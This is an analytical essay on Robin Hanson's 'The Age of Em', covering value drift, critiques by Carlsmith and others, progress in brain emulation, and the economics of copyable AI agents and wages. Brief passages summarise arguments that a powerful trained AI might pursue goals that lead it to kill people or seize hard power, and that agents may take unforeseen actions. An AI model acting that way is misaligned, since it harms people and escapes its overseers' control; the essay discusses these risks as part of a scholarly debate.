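After chatbots based on large language models became popular, Hanson extended his defence of ems to AI in general in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). He starts from the premise that human cultures are very flexible and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would soon give our descendants values very different from ours, with or without AI. These descendants might even arrive while we are still alive, and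 be more powerful than we are. He therefore thinks that people who fear AI will have the wrong values are mostly afraid of change, and that most people who foresaw past changes would have voted against them too.

Hanson's Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) adds an argument from evolution. He uses "genes" for anything that shapes the behaviour of our descendants, which for humans now mostly means culture. AIs learn from our culture and will pass some of it on, so he counts them as our descendants. He argues that natural selection doesn't favour people who put their own generation ahead of later ones. He compares people who want to hold AI back to people who would ban leaving Earth in case the settlers' descendants came back to attack it.

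This explains why a preference for one's own generation might die out, but not why anyone should give it up. Bostrom had already given a counterexample in 2004. If a plague killed every mammal, it would have been fitter than mammals, but nobody would think the outcome good. Hanson would presumably answer that a plague inherits nothing we value. But then his argument depends on how much of what we value AIs will inherit, and calling them descendants doesn't settle that.

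Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) makes a similar reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he summarises them, they argue that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it is powerful, that most things it could want would lead it to kill us, and that few such minds would feel joy. He objects that, by the same reasoning, we would have to condemn any descendants changed by selection or training. Some people told him that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's, but he saw much less difference between the two than they did.

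*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, recounts an exchange in which Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pressed Hanson on this. She thought people's instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as wanting to be happy, stays much the same, perhaps because we are all the same kind of animal. Hanson replied that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us. If Grace is right, ems are much safer successors than most, since they start as copies of the brain that holds this core. They would gradually lose this advantage as tweaks to their minds accumulated.

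The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Hanson in January 2024 in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, part of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He reads Hanson as claiming both that AIs will be more like us than worriers expect and that future humans will be less like us. He thinks Hanson gives too little support for the first claim. A system trained to do human jobs needn't have human values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. Ems start with human values, so the worry about training hardly applies to them, but the worry about power fully does.

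Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting. Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped us from creating them. For him, the test is whether the Greeks themselves, after full reflection, would be glad they had left us alone. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. But Hanson says reasoning played little part in how values changed. If so, the Greeks might still have been horrified after reflection, and following their example would mean accepting a future that would horrify us even if we understood it.

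Looking at em life as a typical em does can correct mistakes, such as imagining dirt and hunger where there would be none. But we can't use it to decide between our values and theirs, because almost any surviving population would approve of itself.

Carlsmith still thinks Hanson has found a real difficulty. He is uneasy about people today trying to control what future people will value, though he says this need not be brainwashing, since choosing what kind of person will exist is different from altering someone who already does. In his next essay, he argues that the unease should grow, because if small differences in values can ruin the future, more and more agents start to look dangerous, potentially including other humans. Anyone who follows Alexander in defending arbitrary values whatever the consequences would have to say where that defence stops.

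### Drift and selection

In recent years Hanson himself has become alarmed about changing values. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he says that old people find that even their culture's deepest values seem to have changed. He argues that cultural evolution is humanity's superpower "and we broke it", as *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* puts it. When many cultures compete, those with harmful habits shrink or copy their neighbours. A single global culture has few rivals to lose to or learn from, so its values can drift in a harmful direction for a long time. He was still making this argument in 2026, in a short talk called *Cultural Drift*.

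His main example is the low birth rate, which he called a temporary aberration in 1994. Both descriptions can be true, because selection may still correct the problem, but possibly by replacing today's culture with the descendants of the Amish and similar groups, much as in the Hutterite calculation. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* doubts that this will happen within two centuries, since the Amish may change as they grow and could rediscover liberal values. That is a fair objection to the forecast, but it doesn't explain what else would raise birth rates.

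Hanson is calm about childless ems who work nearly all the time, yet he worries about small families. These attitudes are consistent if he judges a way of life by whether it can sustain itself. An em clan with bad habits soon loses its hardware to a better clan, so the habits that remain are those that work. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson applies this standard to whatever comes after humanity.

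They fit less well with his advice to look at a culture from inside before rejecting it. Many people with one child or none enjoy their lives and are proud of them. Hanson knows their culture from inside, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as writing that its songs and stories bring tears to his eyes. He still sees it as broken and says he can't stay loyal to it. His advice allows for this, since he never said that everyone who looks closely must approve. But Alexander also looked closely at the em world before rejecting it, and Hanson has no better reason to overrule him than people in a shrinking culture have to overrule Hanson.

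Ems might also suffer the kind of drift Hanson fears. They would live in only a few large cities, so citywide norms, such as how to treat retired ems or biological humans, would face few competing norms. If ems run at a thousand times human speed, those norms could go through a thousand years of change in one calendar year, with hardly any selection to correct them.

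## Did deep learning make the scenario obsolete?

Hanson's forecast requires ems to arrive before any other machine can do most human jobs. It also requires that nobody design a better mind during the year or two he expects the em era to last. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, makes the first condition look very unlikely and the second doubtful.

### Copying or designing

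The case for emulation coming first rests on the porting argument, which holds that scientists might copy a brain long before they can explain how it thinks. Hanson also believes that minds are far more complex than they feel from the inside, which fits his view that innovation mostly comes in small pieces. If he is right, designing a mind from scratch would take a very long time.

Alexander reports the book's figures on Slate Star Codex. Hanson thought emulation would take roughly a century. He accepted that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years and that none considered ems a plausible route to it. But he gave more weight to experienced researchers who told him informally that their own field had made only 5–10% of the needed progress in 20 years. He therefore concluded that human-level AI would probably take at least 400 years.

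At a constant pace, covering 5% of the distance in 20 years means 400 years for the whole distance, and 10% means 200, so Hanson's figure matches the more pessimistic answers. That figure also depends heavily on the pace staying constant. If a field covers 5% of the distance in its first 20 years and then doubles its pace every 20 years, it covers 75% in 80 years and finishes about six years later. The first 20 years had already passed when Hanson asked, so AI would arrive well before his date for ems.

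Alexander expected AI research to speed up, since a larger economy would give it more money and better tools. Hanson had argued in the book that progress usually increases much less than proportionately with funding. Alexander looked up the paper Hanson cited and found that it was about government funding and crop yields.

Alexander's main complaint was that Hanson held AI and brain emulation to different standards. Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers but, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientist when brain scanning and simulation might be ready. The complaint is fair. If asked in 2016 how far the field had come towards emulating a human brain, a neuroscientist might well have said less than 5%, since nobody could yet simulate a worm convincingly.

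He also argued that engineers usually succeed without copying biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. These examples are a little too easy, because a plane only has to fly, while an employer of ems wants everything a good lawyer knows. Alexander's guess was still better, because neural networks could learn much of what lawyers know from written text.

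Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, was least sure of the same premise. He doubted that intelligence is so hard to understand that ems would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built AI from scratch. He also doubted that ems would stay too opaque for engineers to change them dramatically. Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an em's IQ, but McCluskey wondered whether similar tweaks to an emulated bonobo might produce something more intelligent than a human. He still thought the scenario worth studying, even if its chance was much less than 50%. But he noted that Hanson doesn't say what to do about a modest probability of a huge risk from superintelligent software.

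### What happened instead

By late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous conjectures that had defeated mathematicians. The companies that train these models don't fully understand how they work. Hanson had assumed that copying a mind was the only approach that didn't require understanding how it works, but training doesn't require that either. The researchers he asked may have been right about how little they understood, but understanding mattered less than he thought.

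Hanson kept his long timelines as deep learning advanced. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he put AI at least a century away and perhaps several. He gave a median date of 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He also guessed that emulation was a bit more likely than large language models to get there first. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition to a much faster economy sometime in the next few centuries. He thought AI was its most likely cause, perhaps as ems and perhaps in "more alien forms". Hanson presented *The Age of Em* again at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico in 2026.

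Hanson's caution comes partly from experience. In 1983 he read about dramatic AI demonstrations and left graduate school to work on AI, expecting a breakthrough that didn't come. Similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, so he prefers to look at how much income AI earns. People earn far more than machines do for their owners, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. He said it would be time to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share of income became high.

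People still earn most of the world's income, so by this measure Hanson has no reason yet to change his mind. But the question of whether AI or emulation comes first is about what machines can do, and income lags behind that. Firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a machine may be able to do a job long before anybody pays for it.

Most people who follow AI closely now expect human-level AI far earlier than Hanson does. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is 110 years earlier than Hanson's median for human-level AI. Events haven't yet refuted Hanson's date, but his guess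 that emulation will come first is much more doubtful, because human-level AI arriving at any time before emulation would refute it.

### How close is an emulated brain?

Emulation has advanced too, though mostly in very small animals. In September 2026, researchers published a complete connectome, or map of neural wiring, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that it covers more than 166,000 neurons. Modellers can use the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

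Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. He concluded that most of them don't run a full loop from the senses to movement, and that nobody has uploaded a fly. The *Beat Saber* fly's maker had overtrained it on one track, and it barely used what it saw.

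More careful work is under way. At a neuroscience meeting in Washington in November, researchers presented a model that connects the fly's wiring to its 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles (Xu Yue 2026, China Science Daily). When they prompted the digital fly to turn, a group of neurons running down from its brain became active in much the same pattern as in living flies. Activating those neurons directly also made it turn.

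For larger animals, the online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, lists only fragments. Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, based on the same research, describes what modellers have done with them.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Simulations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten whole nervous systems | Basic movement in a simulated body |
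| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | A female brain; a male brain and nerve cord | Parts of feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, out of more than 400 | 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Every neuron in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

The human simulation is less impressive than it sounds. In 2024, a team at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion model neurons for about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120 of normal speed. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

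### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome is essentially a table of counts. Mineault writes A_ij for the number of connections, or synapses, that run from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i. The simplest simulation of the whole fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, turns these counts into signals in roughly this way:

input to neuron i = w · Σ_j A_ij · s_j

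Here s_j is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 if it hasn't. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same threshold. The researchers found w, a single number for the entire brain, by trial and error.

When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing taste neurons, the model produced the start of a feeding response, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. That is remarkable for such a crude rule. However, most of the virtual brain was silent, and the model couldn't fly, socialise or learn.

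The rule treats a link of 20 synapses as twice as strong as a link of 10, though in a real brain the smaller link might be stronger. A connectome doesn't record how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or how readily each neuron fires. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it shows which parts of the brain's state affect which others, but gives only part of the information needed for f, the function that determines how that state changes. Flies are also a favourable case, because their brains are much alike and their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas a mammal's cortex depends more on learning.

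Modellers could fill the gaps by recording what each neuron does in a living animal, but nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal's brain at once. The best recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons, and only while researchers hold it still. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second, and no current algorithm can follow all its twists. The worm is therefore harder to record than its 300 neurons suggest, which partly answers Alexander, who took the failure to simulate one as a sign of how far away a human emulation must be.

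Memory may be the hardest part to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay that its author wrote with help from Claude, argues that the critical uncertainty is what rules govern how synapses change over hours and days. A microscope sharp enough to show these changes destroys the tissue, so researchers can look at each synapse only once. Without those rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, too short even for one of Hanson's hour-long spurs. With slightly wrong rules, it might resemble someone after years of taking a drug, recognisably the same person but with a different personality and way of learning.

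### The price of a human brain

The cost of wiring maps has fallen quickly, largely because of AI. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing of each neuron. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts the checking about 80-fold. If it worked that well on a whole mouse brain, checking would cost roughly $90–260 million. Schons now thinks a complete mouse map could be made in about five years for $100 million, using methods that swell the tissue and give each neuron its own coloured label.

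A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Scaling up from the mouse at today's equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that better microscopes could cut the cost of scanning to about $4 billion. The map is only part of an emulation. Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but he says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away.

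These dates are earlier than Hanson's, which is 2116 (a century from 2016). So his forecast for emulation may have been too cautious, and he got the order wrong because he underestimated AI. Past projects are a reason for caution about the optimistic dates. Blue Brain, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, produced useful tools and data but found several of its original goals harder than expected, according to State of Brain Emulation 2025.

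Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The 2026 essay puts the field's funding at probably tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI attracts hundreds of billions.

Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't be a copy of any one person. This is awkward for Hanson's economy, which depends on copying people who already know the job. A generic emulation wouldn't have a lawyer's training, for example. Somebody would have to teach it, which is possible only if it can learn.

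### Would there be any work left for ems?

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended the scenario against the possibility that AI comes first. He used Windows 10 as his example of a new version of software replacing an old one, so he probably wrote the post before Windows 11 came out in late 2021, and therefore before chatbots became popular.

Hanson starts from the fact that new technologies often fail to eliminate old ones. Asphalt carries nearly all traffic, but people who own cars still walk. An old technology lasts if the new one's advantage varies a lot from use to use. Suppose AI does the average task ten times more cheaply than an em. If the ratio is close to ten for every task, ems get no work. If it ranges from a thousand to a tenth, ems keep the tasks they do more cheaply. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expects such a range.

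Human brains today also run on biological hardware that barely improves, which is a handicap ems would avoid by running on the same computers as other software. Say a bookkeeper who needs $50,000 a year loses her job to a program that costs $20,000. An em of her that costs $8,000 could win the job back. Hanson therefore expects ems to take back many tasks that people had recently lost to computers. He also thinks brains integrate their knowledge better than ordinary software, which engineers build from separate modules and which becomes hard to adapt as it ages.

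The argument would fail if somebody invented a general AI that did nearly all mental tasks better than anything else. Hanson called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to do this through a few key insights. He instead expected society to accumulate many specific tools, which would leave gaps for ems to fill.

Hanson was right that no single team would have general AI to itself, since several companies now sell broadly capable models. But having several developers doesn't imply gaps between advances in different kinds of work. The same model can write software, translate a contract and prove a theorem, so an improvement in training can affect thousands of kinds of work at once, whoever makes it. He treated a broad advance as if it had to come from a single inventor.

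His point about hardware is also weaker against AI than against people. Suppose a model does a job on 100 processors and an em needs 20,000. Cheaper processors reduce both costs by the same proportion, so the em remains 200 times more expensive. To compete, it would need much more efficient software or a job that the model can't do. Hanson might say that social skills will supply such jobs, but one of his readers pointed out that cash machines took over work from bank clerks even though the clerks had relationships with their customers.

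Hanson went on to claim that the scenario would stay relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. This is partly true, because an em's wage would still be close to the cost of its hardware and employers could still use spurs. But if AI systems earned the other 90% for their owners, those owners would probably have more influence than the clans over how cities were built and governed. Much of what the book says about politics would then apply only to a minority.

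In the post, Hanson put the unconditional chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80%, up from the book's own figure, which the post gives as 5% and Alexander quotes as 10%. He offered even-odds bets that, within some number of economic doublings after an em becomes as cheap as the median human worker, more than some share of world income would go to em work and the book would be a good guide to that period. He left the number of doublings and the share of income open. Nobody can settle such a bet until ems are that cheap, so the arrival of AI doesn't refute the claim, but someone who thinks ems will never be that cheap has no way to win.

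### Sooner, and harder to employ

AI can speed up the development of emulation, and already has by tracing neurons. It can also help fill in what the maps leave out. In 2024, researchers including Mason McGill, who presented the walking fly, built an artificial neural network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect moving objects. Xu reports that the network's predictions of individual neurons' activity matched recordings from real flies. If similar methods worked for the rest of the brain, scientists could infer much of what they can't record.

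*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with superintelligent AI, a human emulation would take about a year. Software could take over the checking, which at current rates would need about 300 billion hours of human work. But somebody would still have to slice, stain and photograph the tissue, and would probably test the whole process on mice first, because scanning destroys the brain and a mistake can't be undone. Schons likewise expects chemistry and physical handling to limit how much AI can speed up the work. Scanning would then probably mature last, when computers were already cheap. Hanson expects that order to produce a narrow transition that people see coming.

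Hanson has given another reason why ems may need AI. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects that the world's population will peak in about thirty years and that innovation will then "grind to a halt", perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives in time to replace the missing workers. Progress towards emulation would presumably stop too, so ems might be possible only if AI came first.

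The first ems would also be very expensive. The essay's central estimate is that running one em at human speed would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. It projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 ems if all of them were used for that. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per processor, an em would cost about $350 million a year. That cost would have to fall 3,500-fold to match a worker paid $100,000. If computing prices halved every two years, as Hanson's growth model assumes, this would take about 24 years, until around 2050. That is close to Schons's optimistic date, but the em would then be competing with AI models that had become cheaper at the same rate.

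People might want emulations for other reasons, such as testing psychiatric drugs or surviving their own deaths. But ems could compete for ordinary paid work only if somebody made them much more efficient than a faithful copy of a brain. AI that could solve the remaining problems of emulation could probably help with this too, by finding which parts of a mind the work doesn't require. McCluskey doubted the assumption that nobody can redesign ems, and if advanced AI builds the first ones, that assumption might fail within months of their arrival.

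## Which conclusions carry over to AI models that can be copied?

Ems may arrive too late to take many jobs, but firms already copy AI models, and much of *The Age of Em* is about what happens when employers can copy workers. *Welcome to the decade of Em* (Ozyrus, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, used the name "Ems" for agents built on the language models of the time. Ozyrus imagined a company that replaces its marketing department with a fleet of agents and one human expert who checks their work. Once the expert starts approving everything unchanged, another agent takes over the checking. Ozyrus expected this period to last "a decade of Em at best". A reader replied that Hanson's em era lasted only about two years.

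An AI agent resembles a spur, one kind of em. Both start as copies of something already trained, work on one task and then end, and they lose what they learned unless they leave notes. But a spur also remembers a human life, belongs to a clan and has views about its own future. Some of the book's conclusions depend only on the features that agents and spurs share, while others depend on the spur's human memories, clan or views about its future.

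| What the book assumes | Does it hold for AI models? | Conclusions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies are cheap and exact | Yes | Labour costs little more than its hardware; firms copy proven teams |
| One round of training serves every copy | Yes | Firms spend heavily on training, and a few originals do most of the work |
| Speed can vary | Partly | Fast managers; workers crowded close together |
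| Workers have human motives | Not clearly | Rest, friendship, retirement, politics |
| Workers own themselves and keep their pay | No, under present law | Savings, loans to copies, votes |
| Copies see one another as family or as one person | Not clearly | Clan loyalty; willingness to end |

Hanson's conclusion about speed carries over only in part, because a language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Extra processors help up to a point, after which further speed costs more per word. Firms therefore tend to run many copies side by side, whereas Hanson would have one em do 21 managers' jobs at 21 times the speed.

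Pay differs more between ems and AI models. The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay makes copies only while she thinks their lives would be worth living, which is the first limit on how far her wage can fall. Nobody needs a language model's consent to run another copy, so the price of its work can fall to the cost of running it plus whatever markup its developer can charge. Competition limits that markup, especially competition from models that anyone can download, which are similar to Hanson's "open source" ems. "Subsistence" here refers to the price of the work rather than the worker's standard of living, because the money goes to the owners of the model and the hardware.

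### Can economists treat agents as people?

Hanson applies the human sciences to ems because their brains are human. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider whether the same could be done for AI agents. In some experiments, language models choose among risks and rewards much as textbook economic agents do, and where they differ, they often show human biases. But Hadfield and Koh advise against simply replacing workers with AI in economic models. Other experiments cast doubt on whether language models have stable preferences, and results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Small differences from human behaviour can also grow large when many agents interact, and developers can't be sure what goals their training has produced. These are strong reasons not to apply Hanson's chapters on work habits and politics to AI,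 though they don't undermine his use of psychology for early ems.

In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson compared ems with language models and discussed how human brains, like old software, rot. An em would carry its habits through a career of about a subjective century, while developers usually replace a language model with a newly trained one within a year or so. Employers of AI therefore have less to fear from this kind of ageing, but each replacement may behave differently from the model they had learned to trust.

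Hadfield and Koh expect roughly what Hanson does about the size of firms. Large firms are hard to run because people communicate slowly and mostly dislike work, whereas AI agents exchange information almost instantly and designers can at least try to train them not to shirk. The chapter describes a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which the cost of combining different skills in one firm gradually falls, until the economy suddenly shifts from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

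Copies also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. If each of a thousand independent lawyers has a 1% chance of misreading a new law, about ten will get it wrong. If all thousand are copies that read the law in the same way, probably none will, but there is a 1% chance that nearly all will. Hadfield and Koh point to the 2010 "Flash Crash", which erased about $1 trillion of share value in 15 minutes and which trading algorithms probably made worse. Hanson's economy, with its few hundred original minds, would have the same weakness.

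There is no settled legal way to determine which agent did what. Hadfield and Koh describe two possible responses. A government could require every agent that signs a contract to have a registered human or firm that answers for it. But courts rarely hold people liable for what they couldn't foresee, and an agent told to "go make $1 million" might do many things its owner couldn't foresee. Alternatively, a government could make agents legal persons, like corporations, with assets that a court can seize. This would make them more like Hanson's self-owning ems, but it would also raise the problem he saw with spurs. An owner could give every risky job to a new copy that owns almost nothing, so a successful lawsuit against it would recover almost nothing. Hanson's remedy is to make the copy's whole clan liable. The nearest equivalent for AI models is to make the owner or developer pay.

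### A ceiling on human pay

Employers won't go on paying a person more for a task than it costs to have a machine do all of it. If an hour of the person's work takes an AI system n hours of processor time, and a processor rents for r an hour, then the hourly wage w in that task has a ceiling:

w ≤ n · r

If AI needs ten processor-hours to do an hour of human work, and each costs $2, that work pays a person at most $20 an hour. Hanson's 1998 growth model includes the same rule for machines that replace workers one for one. The limit applies only where the machine does the whole task and the customer doesn't mind a machine doing it. Someone who does the part of a job that AI can't do may well earn more.

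In 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created the widely used programming tool Bun, had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrite it in another programming language. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, which turned some 500,000 lines of code into more than a million in 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

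The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* uses a figure of $300,000 a year for the cost of an engineer. If the small team means four people, it would have cost $1.2 million at that rate, about seven times as much as the AI. Dividing the AI's bill by four gives a pay ceiling of about $41,000 a year for an engineer who did only this kind of rewrite. That would be a drastic pay cut, but still far above subsistence.

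Even that figure applies to very few people. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that migrations lasting years were rare before AI because they were impractical. One at the software company Sentry took about ten engineers 18 months and cost perhaps $2–4 million, for only 95,000 lines of code. Without AI, Bun would probably have stayed in its old language, so the rewrite didn't deprive four engineers of a year's pay. A rewrite is also unusually easy to automate, since the old program shows what the new one should do. And Sumner still had to decide that the job was worth doing and supervise it, and the ceiling doesn't cover those tasks.

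The ceiling also disappears when the machine is unavailable. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Claude Fable, the version Sumner used, was unavailable for a time because of US export controls. Hanson expects limits on copying ems to fail unless nearly every country enforces them, but here one government's rule stopped customers from using the model at any price.

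### Could wages fall below what people need?

If AI could do every task, the wage ceiling would apply to everyone, and living standards for people without capital would depend on the price of renting computing power. Restrepo (2025) studies such an economy in *We Won't be Missed*. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and live performance. Growth would stall without more bottleneck work, but not without more supplementary work. People's hours are limited, so a growing economy eventually uses AI in every kind of bottleneck work.

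From then on, a worker is worth the computing power she saves. If it takes 50 processors to replace her in the most demanding task she can do, she earns the rent on 50 processors. People whose supplementary work nobody has automated earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise it would pay to automate them. Computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. (This is the condition in which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over institutions.)

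Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who leave the AI economy and produce things the old way. If together they used to make $5 million a year and the AI economy now paid them $4 million, they would be better off leaving. In a competitive market nobody can gain by such a move, so their total wages can't have fallen. The argument applies only to the total, so individual workers may still lose a lot. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, the group has to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo points out that wages and land rents added together would still not fall, but workers who own no land could be worse off.

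His account of the transition resembles Hanson's. If computers are the last thing to become plentiful, firms automate tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. But if computers are plentiful before the algorithms exist, pay in a trade can drop as soon as someone finds a method that works, as in Hanson's surprise transition, where cell models come last.

Hanson and Restrepo agree on the ceiling on wages but disagree about how the rent on a processor changes over time. In Restrepo's model, doubling both computing power and labour doubles output, so an extra processor always earns the same amount. In Hanson's, the rent keeps falling because returns diminish and computers keep getting cheaper. Restrepo assumes how fast computing power grows. But if processors got cheaper to build while their rent stayed constant, building them would become increasingly profitable, and firms would presumably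 keep building until they ran short of something else. Hanson's assumption therefore looks more realistic for the long run.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the scarce resource into the equation:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y, A, L and K are output, technology, labour (by people and AI) and capital, much as in Hanson's equation, and W is land or anything else that investment can't increase. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by s^(−c). If c is 0.1, for example, ten doublings of labour and capital cut the wage in half, and 33 doublings cut it by nine tenths. Better technology can prevent this if it raises output by about 7% for each doubling. Technology therefore has to improve by 7% a year if the economy doubles every year, and by 7% a month if it doubles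 every month, as in Hanson's book. Hanson's 1998 model assumed that technology improves by 1% a year.

Barnett thinks innovation might keep wages up for many years after AI can do every job. He doubts it can do so forever, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As progress slows, the economy would become Malthusian again. In the past, when farm wages fell below what people needed to eat, people died, and the shortage of workers brought wages back up. But AI workers need only energy and hardware, which could cost less than a person's food, so human wages could fall below human subsistence and stay there. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance of this within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could live on dividends, welfare or charity,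 as Hanson thinks biological humans could.

Comparative advantage doesn't rule out human wages too low to buy food. The principle holds that people and machines both gain by specialising in what they do relatively best and trading. It guarantees that there is some work worth paying a person to do, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum wage for that work.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell shows how much wages depend on details like these. If AI and people are perfect substitutes and doubling every input doubles output, adding robots is like adding people, and a larger population with as much capital per person needn't earn less. Wages could even rise if building a robot takes much more capital than equipping a worker. They reliably fall if output grows proportionally less than inputs, as it does when land runs short. But natural resources account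 for a small share of income today, so Trammell thinks this effect is weak for now.

Wages can also collapse without any shortage of land. Trammell considers an economy where firms can put capital either into tools for workers or into machines that run without them. If the machines improve much faster than the tools, investors stop funding the tools. A haulage firm that can buy driverless lorries has little reason to buy any with a cab, and a driver without a lorry produces almost nothing. This seems more worrying in the near term, because it could begin long before the world runs out of land.

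*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, an earlier study by Korinek and Suh, found that wages collapse once machines can do everything. Trammell objects to its calculation of how low wages would settle. The calculation changes one feature of today's economy and holds another fixed, but holding something else fixed would be just as reasonable and could give a very different wage. Trammell says Korinek agreed that nothing in particular justified the choice.

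Hanson's claim about ems is therefore more secure than any similar claim about people, because it holds whatever the hardware costs. Whether human pay falls below the cost of food depends on how fast the number of machines grows compared with technology, land and the tools people use. Trammell also suggests that governments might share out the gains because high taxes don't discourage robots from working the way they discourage productive people.

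### Who checks the work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, agree with Hanson that pay for any work with measurable results falls towards the cost of computing, however prestigious the job or long the training. But they expect human checking to become the scarce resource. Computing and data keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result falls far more slowly because verification takes human time and experience. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a firm can profit by using the output unchecked while other people bear part of the risk.

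Bun shows how large the gap can be. To review a million lines in 11 days, one person would have to read 63 lines a minute without sleeping. A commenter under a repost of *The Rustification of Bun* asked whether anybody believed that had happened, and another assumed AI had done the reviewing. If a careful engineer can check 2,000 lines a day, a full review would take 500 working days, or about two years, and at $300,000 a year it would cost over three times as much as the AI's work. A firm can run automatic tests instead, but these catch only the faults somebody thought to test for.

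Using AI to check AI doesn't fully solve the problem, according to Catalini and colleagues, because the checker tends to share the blind spots of the system that did the work. They also worry about a shortage of human checkers, since people learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and firms automate those jobs first. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Experienced staff also write down what they know, which helps train their replacements.

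Restrepo thinks that the economy would barely be affected if people stopped working, but Catalini and colleagues disagree. Their argument is weaker where a machine can check whether an answer is right, as a proof checker does in mathematics, and stronger where someone has to judge whether the result is what people wanted.

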